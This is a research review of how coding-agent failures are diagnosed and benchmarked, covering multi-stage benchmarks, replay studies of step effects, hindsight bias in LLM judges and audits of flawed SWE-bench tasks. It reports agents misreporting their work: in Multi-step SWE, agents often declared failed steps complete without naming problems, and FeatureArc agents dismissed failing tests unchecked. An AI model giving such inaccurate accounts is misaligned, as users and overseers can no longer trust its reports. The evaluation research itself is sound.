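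A correct fix can also change different code from the reference patch. Kim and colleagues found that in 93.7% of 350 tasks solved by at least two models, every successful model changed exactly the same functions. Similarly, *ContextBench* reports that for 82 tasks with alternative correct patches, the relevant code overlapped by 95% on average. These checks cover only solved tasks, and the tasks that agents fail may allow more varied solutions. For this reason, Majgaonkar and colleagues treat the reference as a guide. If a failed run was attempting a valid fix elsewhere, TRAJEVAL could label it an edit-target failure when the problem was faulty code. This error would make edit-quality failures look less common than they are.

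Low edit recall in a successful run can also be a sign of an incomplete fix that the tests missed. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which the reference patch changes two functions, `escape()` and `urlize()`, to keep them consistent. The agent Trae changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` was still written for the old format. The patch passed because no test covered that path. Kim and colleagues found 106 successful runs with an edit recall below 0.8, including some that changed only some of the functions in the reference patch. Those would be good candidates for a manual check.

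The choice of reference changes the profile most. When Kim and colleagues added the functions that call the changed code or are called by it, along with their files, the reference contained 11.7 times as many files. Average search recall fell from 0.76 to 0.29, and almost every failure became a search failure. When they instead added every function in the changed files, 94.5% of trajectories counted as read failures. They reasonably reject both references, since agents rarely need to read that much. But the narrow reference has the opposite problem, because it treats code that the developers didn't change as irrelevant.

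*ContextBench* examines a failed run that TRAJEVAL would classify as an edit-quality failure, even though the agent's mistake came from not reading enough. The bug was in Requests, a Python library for web traffic, where setting a header to `None` sent the word "None" instead of removing the header. The agent, Prometheus, edited the same function as the reference patch. But it had read only part of a class that the function uses and had not seen the constructor, so it passed the constructor the wrong kind of data and broke 26 tests.

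The expert annotations in *ContextBench* are a better compromise. Annotators followed the dependencies of each reference patch and kept only the code that seemed necessary. They then checked whether GPT-5 could write a passing patch from that code alone in at least one of five attempts. If GPT-5 failed all five times, more annotators worked on the task and agreed on a final version. Each annotation takes about 40 minutes on average, whereas TRAJEVAL gets its reference automatically.

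*ContextBench* also requires an agent to list the code it used before submitting a patch, and measures how much of the relevant code the agent viewed is missing from that list. GPT-5 left out 18% of the relevant code it had viewed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 20%, compared with 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. The two models that left out more also solved fewer tasks, and *ContextBench* concludes that agents often find the right code but fail to use it.

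That conclusion fits the edit-quality result, but the measure depends on what the agents report. Gemini and Devstral also had the highest precision for functions and classes, so they may have just submitted shorter lists. A model can also use a function without listing it, or list one that had no effect on its patch. Researchers could test the conclusion by showing the model the omitted code again just before it writes the patch. If many more tasks then passed, neglected code would be a real cause of failure.

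## How failures carry over between requests in FeatureArc

TRAJEVAL and SWE-RPG analyse attempts at a single request. But developers often ask an agent to extend what it has just built, so its earlier mistakes carry over into the next request. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much this affects later work, using 73 tasks from 53 open-source projects in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each task has 2 to 10 stages, and each stage is a new request to develop the same feature further.

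In one task, the first stage adds a function, `app.run()`, that starts a job and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the job to finish. The third lets users supply files. If `app.run()` returns the wrong identifier, `app.runAndWait()` will probably fail even if the agent writes it correctly.

To build a task, language-model agents search a project's history for successive changes to one feature. The pipeline removes those changes from the finished code to create the starting point, then puts them back one at a time. It checks each stage's fail-to-pass and regression tests on the code from just before and after the change. A model then writes a specification that describes the required behaviour and lists the names, signatures and error messages that the agent being tested needs. Of 100 candidate tasks, Wang and colleagues excluded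 seven for defects, such as tests of unspecified behaviour, and kept 73 after a manual check.

The agent receives the specification for one stage at a time and has up to four hours per stage. It keeps the same code and conversation throughout. A stage passes if all its hidden tests pass, but the agent is never told whether it passed, and it receives the next specification even after a failure. A final set of tests checks the whole feature. The ten agents were GPT-6 Astra in Codex and nine other models in Claude Code, including Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and Hunyuan 4 Preview. Most of the researchers work for Tencent, which develops Hunyuan.

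### Hard requests and broken code

Across all agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage, but only 28.5% passed the final test of the whole feature. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on both, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

A later stage can have a low pass rate because the request is hard or because agents reach it with broken code. Suppose agents complete a request 70% of the time on working code and 20% of the time on broken code. If 60% of them start with working code, the pass rate is 50%. If only 20% do, the pass rate for the same request is 30%.

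Splitting the results by the previous stage's outcome helps separate the effect of earlier failures from the difficulty of later requests. In FeatureArc, agents passed a stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. When they had passed all the earlier stages, the pass rate stayed between 66.6% and 77.7% at the second, third and later stages, with no downward trend. Later requests therefore don't seem much harder in themselves, although runs that reach later stages without a failure come disproportionately from strong agents and easy tasks, which could hide an increase in difficulty.

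Three LLM judges also looked for inherited defects in the failed later stages. By majority vote, they found that an earlier defect contributed to 72.9% of these failures and fully explained 47.1%. The paper's first author labelled 90 stages without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with them on all 90.

Most failures that agents carried forward were in behaviour that had never worked. Among runs whose new feature worked at the end, only 3.3% had broken other behaviour in the project. Some inherited failures may also be small. In 228 stages, the agent's code kept the hidden tests from compiling, often because a function or other name was missing. Earlier specifications had already asked for 30.5% of the missing names. One such omission can make every test in a later stage fail, even if the new code is good and a user could fix it in a minute.

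### Comparing agents on the same stage

The gap between 70.2% and 22.6% doesn't by itself show that one failure caused the next, because weak agents fail more often at every stage, and so does any agent on a hard task. To remove differences between tasks, Wang and colleagues compared agents at the same stage of the same task. For 109 of the 190 later stages, some agents had passed the previous stage and others had failed it. On average, 72.6% of the first group passed the fail-to-pass tests, compared with 29.0% of the second. This 44-point gap is almost as large as the original 48-point gap.

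The agents that passed the previous stage may still have been better agents. On working code, where all earlier stages had passed, the best agent passed 79.2% of its next stages and the worst passed 60.0%. Even if every comparison had been between those two, general ability would explain only about 19 of the 44 points. An agent can also fail both stages because it is unusually weak on that task, for example if it doesn't know a library. Inherited code probably explains a large part of the gap, but the comparison doesn't show exactly how much.

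Changing the starting code is a more direct test. In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave older models 98 tasks from seven projects and scored each result on how much new behaviour worked and how little old behaviour broke. Agents scored over 80% when each task started from the developers' code, but at most 38% when they continued from their own. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so the drop must come from what the agents carried over, which includes a long conversation as well as faulty code. The conversation seemed to matter much less in FeatureArc, where stages in which the harness had condensed it differed from comparable stages by only 5 to 6 points.

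*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison and reports that agents could solve 57% of their failed rounds when they started from reference code. This is much weaker evidence of inherited damage than it appears, because the benchmark ends a run at its first failure and counts all the remaining rounds as failed. The comparison includes 2,931 failures at round 7, but the paper's token data show only 699 attempts that passed round 6 and could have continued. The agents must therefore never have attempted most of the "failed" rounds. The 57% is also close to the ordinary pass rate from reference code, which was 52% to 57% in rounds 3 to 8.

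Shen and colleagues stop the main runs at the first failure because later results on broken code are hard to interpret. This makes the point of failure clear, but these runs can't show what agents do with broken code.

### Agents' own tests and the hidden tests

Agents in FeatureArc could write and run their own tests, and in 73.8% of stages the last tests they ran passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Of the 713 stages that came after a failed stage and ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests.

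| Stages | Share passing the hidden tests | Share when the agent's own tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The table shows that self-tests were almost uninformative after both passes and failures, though Wang and colleagues describe them as least reliable right after a failure. They raised the expected pass rate by only one or two points. The previous stage's hidden result was a far better predictor, but the agent didn't have it.

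Failing self-tests also predicted hidden-test failures poorly. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests. In 321 of the 367, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its own changes or older than them. Some of these dismissals must have been right, but the agent checked only 23 of them by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage.

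Unfair hidden tests could also produce this disagreement. To check, the first author examined 60 stages where the agent's tests had passed and covered every acceptance criterion, but the hidden tests failed. None of these stages followed a failed one. The specifications stated the first unmet expectation in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the original code implied it in the other 14. An independent reviewer might have judged some of these differently, but unfair tests don't look like the main explanation. More likely, an agent that misreads a specification builds the same misreading into its tests.

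### Noticing a failure and repairing it

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents fail to detect errors more often than they fail to repair the ones they detect. But the errors that agents notice by themselves may be the easiest to repair, so they might repair a smaller share of any additional errors that better detection helped them find.

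*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also from October 2026 and largely by the same Tencent team, supports this doubt. It describes FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in which a simulated user reports failures and the agent gets up to two chances to repair each stage. Twelve models, all run in Claude Code, fully repaired only 113 of 733 failed stages (15.4%). Nine TypeScript tasks accounted for almost half of the failed stages (354), and agents repaired only 14 of these. On the other tasks they repaired 26%, still far below 34 out of 50.

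Feng and colleagues then reviewed all 263 failed runs and labelled each with the earliest mistake the evidence supported, following a rule much like SWE-RPG's.

| Earliest supported mistake | All failures | On tasks that some models solved | On tasks that no model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour or interface | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| Code doesn't build or run | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| New code not connected to what the user runs | 57 | 33 | 24 |
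| Parts of the program disagree about shared data | 39 | 4 | 35 |
| Stated requirement left out | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Earlier behaviour broken and not restored | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Relevant code not found | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing relevant implemented | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 263 | 155 | 108 |

The first three categories cover three-quarters of the failures. The fourth is much less general than you might expect from its 39 cases, because 35 of them come from nine tasks that all 12 models failed.

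Only 13 failures are labelled mainly as broken earlier behaviour, but 140 have a secondary label indicating that the agent carried a known problem forward. For example, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a task in NextChat, a chat application, after the user reported a failure. In the second stage, it introduced an error that crashed the program. It then added features in the remaining four stages without fixing the crash, and finished with one of six requirements working.

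The review also supports FeatureArc's results on self-tests. In 198 of the 263 failures, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would run or tested a substitute, such as an internal function.

### What a report on sequential work should show

A report on sequential work should break down results by each request's position in the sequence and by the outcome of the previous request. It should also show the agent's own claim beside the hidden verdict. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports some of each. Its benchmark, from November 2026, has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, each a request with a time budget of two to four hours. Nine models attempted every task four times.

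Results by position should include both the share of runs that pass each step and the share that have passed every step so far. In Multi-step SWE, the share passing each step falls from 40.7% in the first fifth of a task to 27.8% in the last fifth, while the share that have passed every step so far falls from 34.9% to 9.0%. Most passes in the last fifth therefore come from runs that failed an earlier step.

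The content of each step also affects whether runs pass it. In one task, agents update an Ethereum tool through 14 versions of the network's rules. Of 36 runs, 15 passed the seventh step, 3 passed the thirteenth and 6 passed the fourteenth, so at least three runs passed the fourteenth after failing the thirteenth. The thirteenth step added new cryptographic operations, so its low pass count may reflect the difficulty of that request as well as failures carried over from earlier steps.

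Zeng and colleagues found an even wider gap than FeatureArc's, with agents passing 70.2% of steps after a passed step and 14.1% after a failed one. They leave running each step from reference code to future work, so they can't yet tell how much of the gap comes from damage inherited from earlier steps and how much from the difficulty of the steps themselves. Until a benchmark has such runs, it can at least compare agents on the same step, as FeatureArc does, and publish the number of runs in each group.

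The agent's report on whether a step is complete matters because users often have no hidden tests. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or missing feature but stopped anyway. Another 19% ended without a final report. Agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit, and agents gave time as a reason for stopping in only 3% of their reports on failed steps.

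On average, out of every 100 steps, agents reported about 59 as complete, and 34 of those had failed. Some of these claims may have been reasonable. In the optimisation tasks, code had to be faster than the reference solution to pass, and 88% of the failed steps still produced correct output. In at least one task, the request as summarised in the paper is only for faster code, so an agent could do what the summary describes and still fail.

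Completion claims should also appear separately for each agent. Of the steps Claude Opus 5.5 reported complete, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps, so its reports give a user some information. Grok 4.7's reports give almost none, because 82% of the steps it reported complete had failed, compared with 86% of all its steps.

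## Whether the blamed step caused the failure

FeatureArc and SWE-Milestone estimate the harm from earlier failures by comparing runs that continue from different code. Most stage labels come without such a comparison. A label marks where a run departed from what the evaluator expected, but the run might have failed even without that departure.

### The effect of one step

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi et al., 2026) tries to measure how much single steps matter. It studies how an agent finds the files that need changing, a part of coding work that is easy to replay. In each of 499 tasks from 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness read an issue and its repository, then named the files without editing anything. The outcome is recall, the share of the reference patch's files that the agent named.

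The effect of a step is the change in the expected outcome when a different action replaces the original one and the earlier history stays the same:

$$\theta_t(a, a') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_{A_t=a'} - Y_{A_t=a} \mid \tau_{1:t-1}\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the action at step t, a is the original action, a′ is the replacement, Y is the outcome, and $\tau_{1:t-1}$ is everything that happened before step t. The 𝔼 is an average, needed because an agent may act differently each time it continues from the same point. For example, if an agent finds 60% of the files on average after searching for a function name at step 6, but would find 80% after opening the settings file instead, the effect of the switch is 0.2.

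To estimate such effects, He and colleagues restart recorded runs partway through:

1. Reset the repository and fix settings such as the time zone, so that commands give the same output as before.
2. Cut the log of the run just before the chosen step and give the agent the shortened log as its history.
3. Let the agent continue to the end eight times, and record its next action and its final recall each time.
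4. If the next actions differ, restart the run from just after the original step as well. The estimate is the average recall from after the step minus the average from before it.
5. If the agent always takes the same next action, replace that action with another one, execute it, and add its real output to the log. The estimate is the average recall after the new action minus the average after the original one.

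Step 4 compares the original action with what the agent usually does at that point, while step 5 compares it with one particular alternative. Both comparisons require a log of everything the agent knew and commands that behave the same way when repeated. He and colleagues checked repeatability by running 100 commands three more times each, and the output was identical every time. Harnesses often condense the conversation in longer runs, but this one never did.

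### Too weak to locate

The team estimated effects at 190 points in 38 tasks, which took about 1,900 continuations and 12.7 hours. Ten of the 190 effects were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. None remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The amount of luck depended mostly on the task. On some tasks nearly all the continuations ended the same way, and on others the outcomes varied a lot. After adjustment for the average outcome, the task explained 64% of the differences in this variability, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The step's position and the type of tool explained almost none of them. A failed run on a highly variable task may therefore contain no single step that decided its outcome.

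But eight continuations are enough to detect only very large effects. If the outcome were success or failure, eight successes out of eight with the new action and four out of eight with the original would give p = 0.08. If there were only one real effect among the 190, it would have to turn eight failures into eight successes to remain significant after the correction. Recall is a finer measure than success or failure, but at half of the points it was the same in every continuation.

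The result therefore means that step effects were too weak to find with this many replays, and He and colleagues note that such effects may still exist. They doubt that more replays alone would solve the problem, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the task. That seems too pessimistic. A task can be unpredictable overall and still have one or two steps that affect the outcome, and more replays would make smaller effects detectable.

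Mistakes in finding files are also unusually easy to recover from. The agent named every reference file in 94% of the tasks, so there were few failures to explain. An agent that misses a file in one search can usually find it in the next, and without the ability to edit, it can't break the code. A bad edit can stay in the code until the end, as when Qwen3-32B overwrote its correct Django fix, so step effects could well be larger in editing. TRAJEVAL also reports that capable models fail mostly after they have found the right files, which means the replay study covers the stage where such agents have the least trouble. The study used only one model in one harness.

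### Judging a step after learning the ending

Suppose a traveller leaves late for the airport, takes the motorway because the traffic report is clear, and misses the flight after an accident blocks the road. A friend who hears the whole story may blame the choice of the motorway, even though it looked like the faster route at the time. If the friend had heard the story only up to that choice, they would probably have criticised the late start instead. An outcome depends partly on the decision and partly on luck, so someone who knows the outcome can mistake bad luck for a bad decision.

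LLM judges usually read the whole run and know that it failed. To test whether this affects their choices, He and colleagues gave a judge two versions of the same 70 runs with the same instructions. One version contained every step and the outcome, while the other contained only the first 60% of each run, without the outcome.

The step the judge blamed moved from an average position of 0.21 in the short version to 0.75 in the full one, where 0 is the start of a run and 1 is the end. It moved later in 59 runs, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one. The team repeated the test with two other judges on 23 of the runs, and the blamed step moved later by 0.43 and 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the first judge.

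Part of this shift comes from the design, because a judge that sees only the first 60% of a run can't choose a later step. A judge that picked steps at random would average 0.3 on the short version and 0.5 on the full one, a shift of 0.2 without any hindsight. The measured shift of 0.54 is much larger, but it may include runs where the most important step came late. The experiment also withheld the later steps and the outcome together, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would let the judge choose only from the first 60% in both versions, and would reveal the later steps and the outcome separately.

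Only 19 of the 70 runs had failed, so the result reflects which steps judges consider important as much as which steps they blame. When the judge saw the full run, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed a reference file, compared with 41% of all steps. Among those steps, it tended to choose late ones. Choices like these can help someone read a long log, but they don't show that a different action would have changed the run's outcome.

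Hindsight can help explain a single failure, since the accident is part of why the traveller missed this flight. But a developer wants to know what to change in future runs, and a change chosen in hindsight can make those runs worse, just as a rule against motorways would make most trips slower. Agreement between judges and people, such as the 92% in SWE-RPG, doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because the people also knew that the runs had failed.

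### A hard issue, a weak model or a bad run

A label can also describe the task more than the run. Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that a run can fail because most models fail the issue, because this model is weak, or because this attempt went badly and another would have succeeded. They examined programs that predict from an unfinished trajectory whether the run will fail.

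Researchers usually score such predictors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The data were 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, of which 994 failed. Predictors that used the trajectory up to step 20 reached an AUROC of about 0.62. Shi and Assunção then scored each run by the share of 16 other models that had failed the same issue. This score used no information from the run itself and reached an AUROC of 0.92.

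*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how that can happen. An agent attempts two Django tasks ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Every run of the easy task gets a risk score of 0.1, and every run of the hard task gets 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failed runs with each of the 10 successful runs gives 100 pairs. The score ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and 18 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within either task, every run has the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

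In Shi and Assunção's data, 99.7% of the pairs compare runs on different issues. On pairs from the same issue, the trajectory predictors scored about 0.60, while model identity alone scored 0.72. On the same-issue pairs where the generally weaker model solved the issue and the stronger one failed, the predictors scored 0.42, worse than guessing, which suggests that they had mostly learned to recognise weak models. Adding their scores to issue difficulty and model identity did not measurably improve the prediction.

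These predictors were simple, using word frequencies or a small 0.6-billion-parameter language model, so a stronger predictor might find more in the same trajectories. The difficulty score isn't a practical alternative, because nobody has 16 other models' results for a new request, but it is a useful baseline. Stage reports need such a baseline too. If agents search badly mainly on hard issues, search failures will correlate with failed runs even if better searching would fix none of them. Shu and colleagues found that many of the failure patterns they detect become more common on harder tasks, so they compare each failed run with a successful run on the same task.

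### What changes when difficulty is held fixed

Controlling for difficulty can reverse a conclusion. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Without controlling for difficulty, a developer might conclude that long runs are going wrong and should be stopped sooner.

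But agents also take more steps on harder tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore compared successful and failed runs on each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. The successful runs were now longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6, and they were longer on 63% of the tasks. Stopping long runs early could therefore cut off some runs that were about to succeed.

The second comparison is between different agents. Stronger agents may simply take more steps, in which case making a weak agent work longer wouldn't help it. The same doubt applies to another finding in the paper, that agents which read more code before their first edit solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while agents with Claude Opus 4.5 read first and solved almost 80%, but these models differ in much more than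 when they start editing. Each agent also kept roughly the same habits on simple and complex tasks, so early editing doesn't explain well why an agent failed one task and solved another.

### Why the same run needs repeating

If researchers hold only the task or only the agent fixed, the runs they compare still differ in the other. To hold both fixed, they need several runs by the same agent on the same task, some successful and some not. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each kind and list this as a limitation.

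Shi and Assunção used an older collection in which two Llama models attempted 522 issues at least four times each. Differences between issues accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between repeated runs for 42%. Only 4.6% came from one model being better suited to particular issues. The models are old and the shares may differ for current ones, but a developer who studies a single failed run can't tell whether it failed because of the issue or because of variation between runs.

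This is compatible with the replay study. He and colleagues found that the task largely determines how unpredictable the outcome is, but luck can still affect the outcome on unpredictable tasks. That luck may not come from any step a judge would notice. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs word by word and found that the runs often diverge within the first few percent of the text, then develop into different strategies.

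Repeated runs also help in choosing between models. Suppose model A solves each issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. At least one of them solves an issue 88% of the time, but two attempts by A would succeed 91% of the time, so the 88% is not evidence that B has strengths A lacks. In Shi and Assunção's main data, the best model solved 76.8% of the issues and at least one of the seven models solved 86.8%, a gap that chance alone could produce.

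Repeated runs let researchers test whether anything in the trajectory separates successful attempts from failed ones, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did for several collections. For Llama models in SWE-agent, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, so some evidence of a failing run builds up over time. For Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, it stayed at about 0.50. Such tests need many runs, because only 22% to 28% of model-task combinations in the three main collections had both a success and a failure.

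### Testing the repair

A developer may reasonably argue that a label is useful if it leads to a repair that works, even without proof that the blamed step caused the failure. *DoVer* (2025) builds a debugging method on this idea. The method treats each label as a hypothesis, changes the suspected step, replays the run from there and checks whether the result improves.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the same idea to grade models that diagnose failures. The failed runs come from simulated office work, such as refunding customers and correcting stock records. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate when the agent's own action is replayed at the same step. The subtraction matters because replaying the agent's own action at a random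 step, which repairs nothing, still led to success 27.7% of the time.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an email that lacked required content. Seven models proposed a corrected email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the original email. Another model instead changed a refund one step earlier. All five of its continuations failed, whereas three in five succeeded when the agent repeated its original refund. The second diagnosis might count as nearly right under a label-based score because it is only one step from the first, even though its repair lowered the success rate.

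Across 62 failures, the 13 diagnosing models raised the success rate by 32 to 51 percentage points. The choice of step also mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain fell from 45 points to 28 when it had to change the last action rather than a step it chose. These effects are far larger than any in the replay study of file finding, probably because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred in at least two of three new attempts and rarely went away on replay. This selection removes most failures caused by bad luck and leaves mistakes that a repair can fix.

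Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose, as a label-based benchmark might. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repair. The comparison is weak evidence against labels because no difference in repair between models was significant after correction.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure, either. The agents were small models, so a stronger model that writes the correct email adds ability as well as undoing a mistake. Many failures may have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for the first action in customer-service tasks after which success was impossible. Replay confirmed such an action in only 66 of 596 failures, and in most of the others the agent had stopped while the goal was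 still reachable. Coding agents can usually undo an edit, so decisive steps in this strict sense are probably rare in their runs too.

A coding team can do the equivalent test by running the agent on the same tasks several times with the repair and several times without it. Rerunning only the failed tasks with the repair would exaggerate its value. If an agent solves each task half the time, a useless repair will appear to fix about half of the agent's failures. The tasks the agent had already solved also need rerunning, because a repair can make the agent fail them, as may have happened with TRAJEVAL's hints.

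## What audits of SWE-bench found among the hardest tasks

Improving an agent cannot fix a failure caused by the benchmark. A task is broken if its description or tests cause correct solutions to be rejected or wrong ones to be accepted. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the 500 were still broken.

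### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required an implementation detail that the description never mentioned. One such task concerns Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had asked for its diagram tool to read type hints, the notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent can fix the problem without a function of that name, but the test file then crashes on its import line before any test runs.

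In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, because they checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod` in a single change. The task describes only one of them, a missing root in certain equations, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

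### What the 59% describes

OpenAI reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found flaws in 82, which is 59.4% of the reviewed tasks and 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of all the tasks are flawed, but that would be 297 tasks, more than twice as many as OpenAI reviewed. The total number of flawed tasks depends on the other 362, which nobody reviewed.

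| Share of the 362 unreviewed tasks that are broken | Broken tasks in total | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 16% |
| 5% | 100 | 20% |
| 20% | 154 | 31% |
| 59.4% | 297 | 59% |

The last row is very unlikely for the kinds of flaw OpenAI found. o3 consistently solved the unreviewed tasks. It could hardly have done so if their tests rejected most correct fixes, unless it had memorised the accepted ones. But tests that accept wrong fixes could be common among these tasks, and an audit of failures wouldn't find them.

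In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also consider OpenAI's sample informative about how evaluations go wrong, but not representative enough to give an estimate for the whole benchmark. OpenAI could have made such an estimate by also reviewing a random selection of the 362 tasks and weighting the two groups by size.

An earlier estimate, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), shows how to do the weighting. Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the tasks that all five top leaderboard submissions had failed and judged 14 of them (35%) invalid. Applying that rate only to the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of 6% for the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gave 10%. OpenAI's 16% is higher than both, even though Brand and Denain had judged strictly to get an upper limit.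 Weighting corrects for the choice of tasks, but not for flaws that reviewers miss or judge differently.

### Why broken tasks collect among the failures

A model fails broken tasks more often than sound ones, so its failures contain a larger share of broken tasks than the benchmark does. Bayes' rule shows how much larger:

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{broken})\,P(\text{broken})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{broken})\,P(\text{broken}) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}$$

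Suppose that 16% of tasks are broken, and that a model fails 90% of the broken tasks and 10% of the sound ones. These two failure rates are invented for the example. The share of its failures that are on broken tasks is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.16}{0.9 \times 0.16 + 0.1 \times 0.84} \approx 0.63$$

The share is 85% for a better model that fails only 3% of the sound tasks. The table gives the counts for both cases on a benchmark with 80 broken tasks and 420 sound ones.

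| | Model that fails 10% of sound tasks | Model that fails 3% of sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on broken tasks | 72 | 72 |
| Failures on sound tasks | 42 | 13 |
| Share of failures on broken tasks | 63% | 85% |
| Pass rate on all 500 tasks | 77% | 83% |
| Pass rate on the sound tasks | 90% | 97% |

The second model fails 70% fewer sound tasks, but its overall pass rate is only six points higher. Real progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed similarly, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

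In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this selection effect directly. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, and had a small model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

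Zhang and colleagues' audit avoids a weakness of OpenAI's, whose reviewers examined tasks already selected because models had failed them. Two language models judged every fail-to-pass check without knowing how often the task had been solved. A suspected flaw counted only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that an agent had written to follow the description. Zhang and colleagues then added missing requirements to some descriptions. On those tasks, the small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. This is good evidence that the missing information had caused many of the failures. The percentages may not apply to SWE-bench Verified, because SWE-Gym never had comparable human screening and the model was much weaker than current ones.

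Broken tasks also distort stage reports. If an agent edits the right Pylint code but gives its helper function a different name from the one the tests expect, TRAJEVAL would probably record an edit-quality failure, and a judge like SWE-RPG's might record a missed requirement. GPT-5 failed 163 SWE-bench Verified tasks in TRAJEVAL's main comparison. If these included all 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed, about half of its stage labels would describe failures that a better agent might not have avoided.

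### Passing tasks that are broken

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks with larger changes and more detailed descriptions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after another audit.

An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

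Because the filter covered every task, these percentages describe the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%, but they could be too low or too high. The filter may have missed broken tasks, and OpenAI reports no human review of unflagged tasks, so it's unclear how often the engineers would have called an ordinary task broken. Zhang and colleagues did include such a control, in which two of the researchers labelled 30 checks that the models had not flagged. One objected to three and the other to one.

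Some of the flaws are small but determine whether an agent passes. In a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

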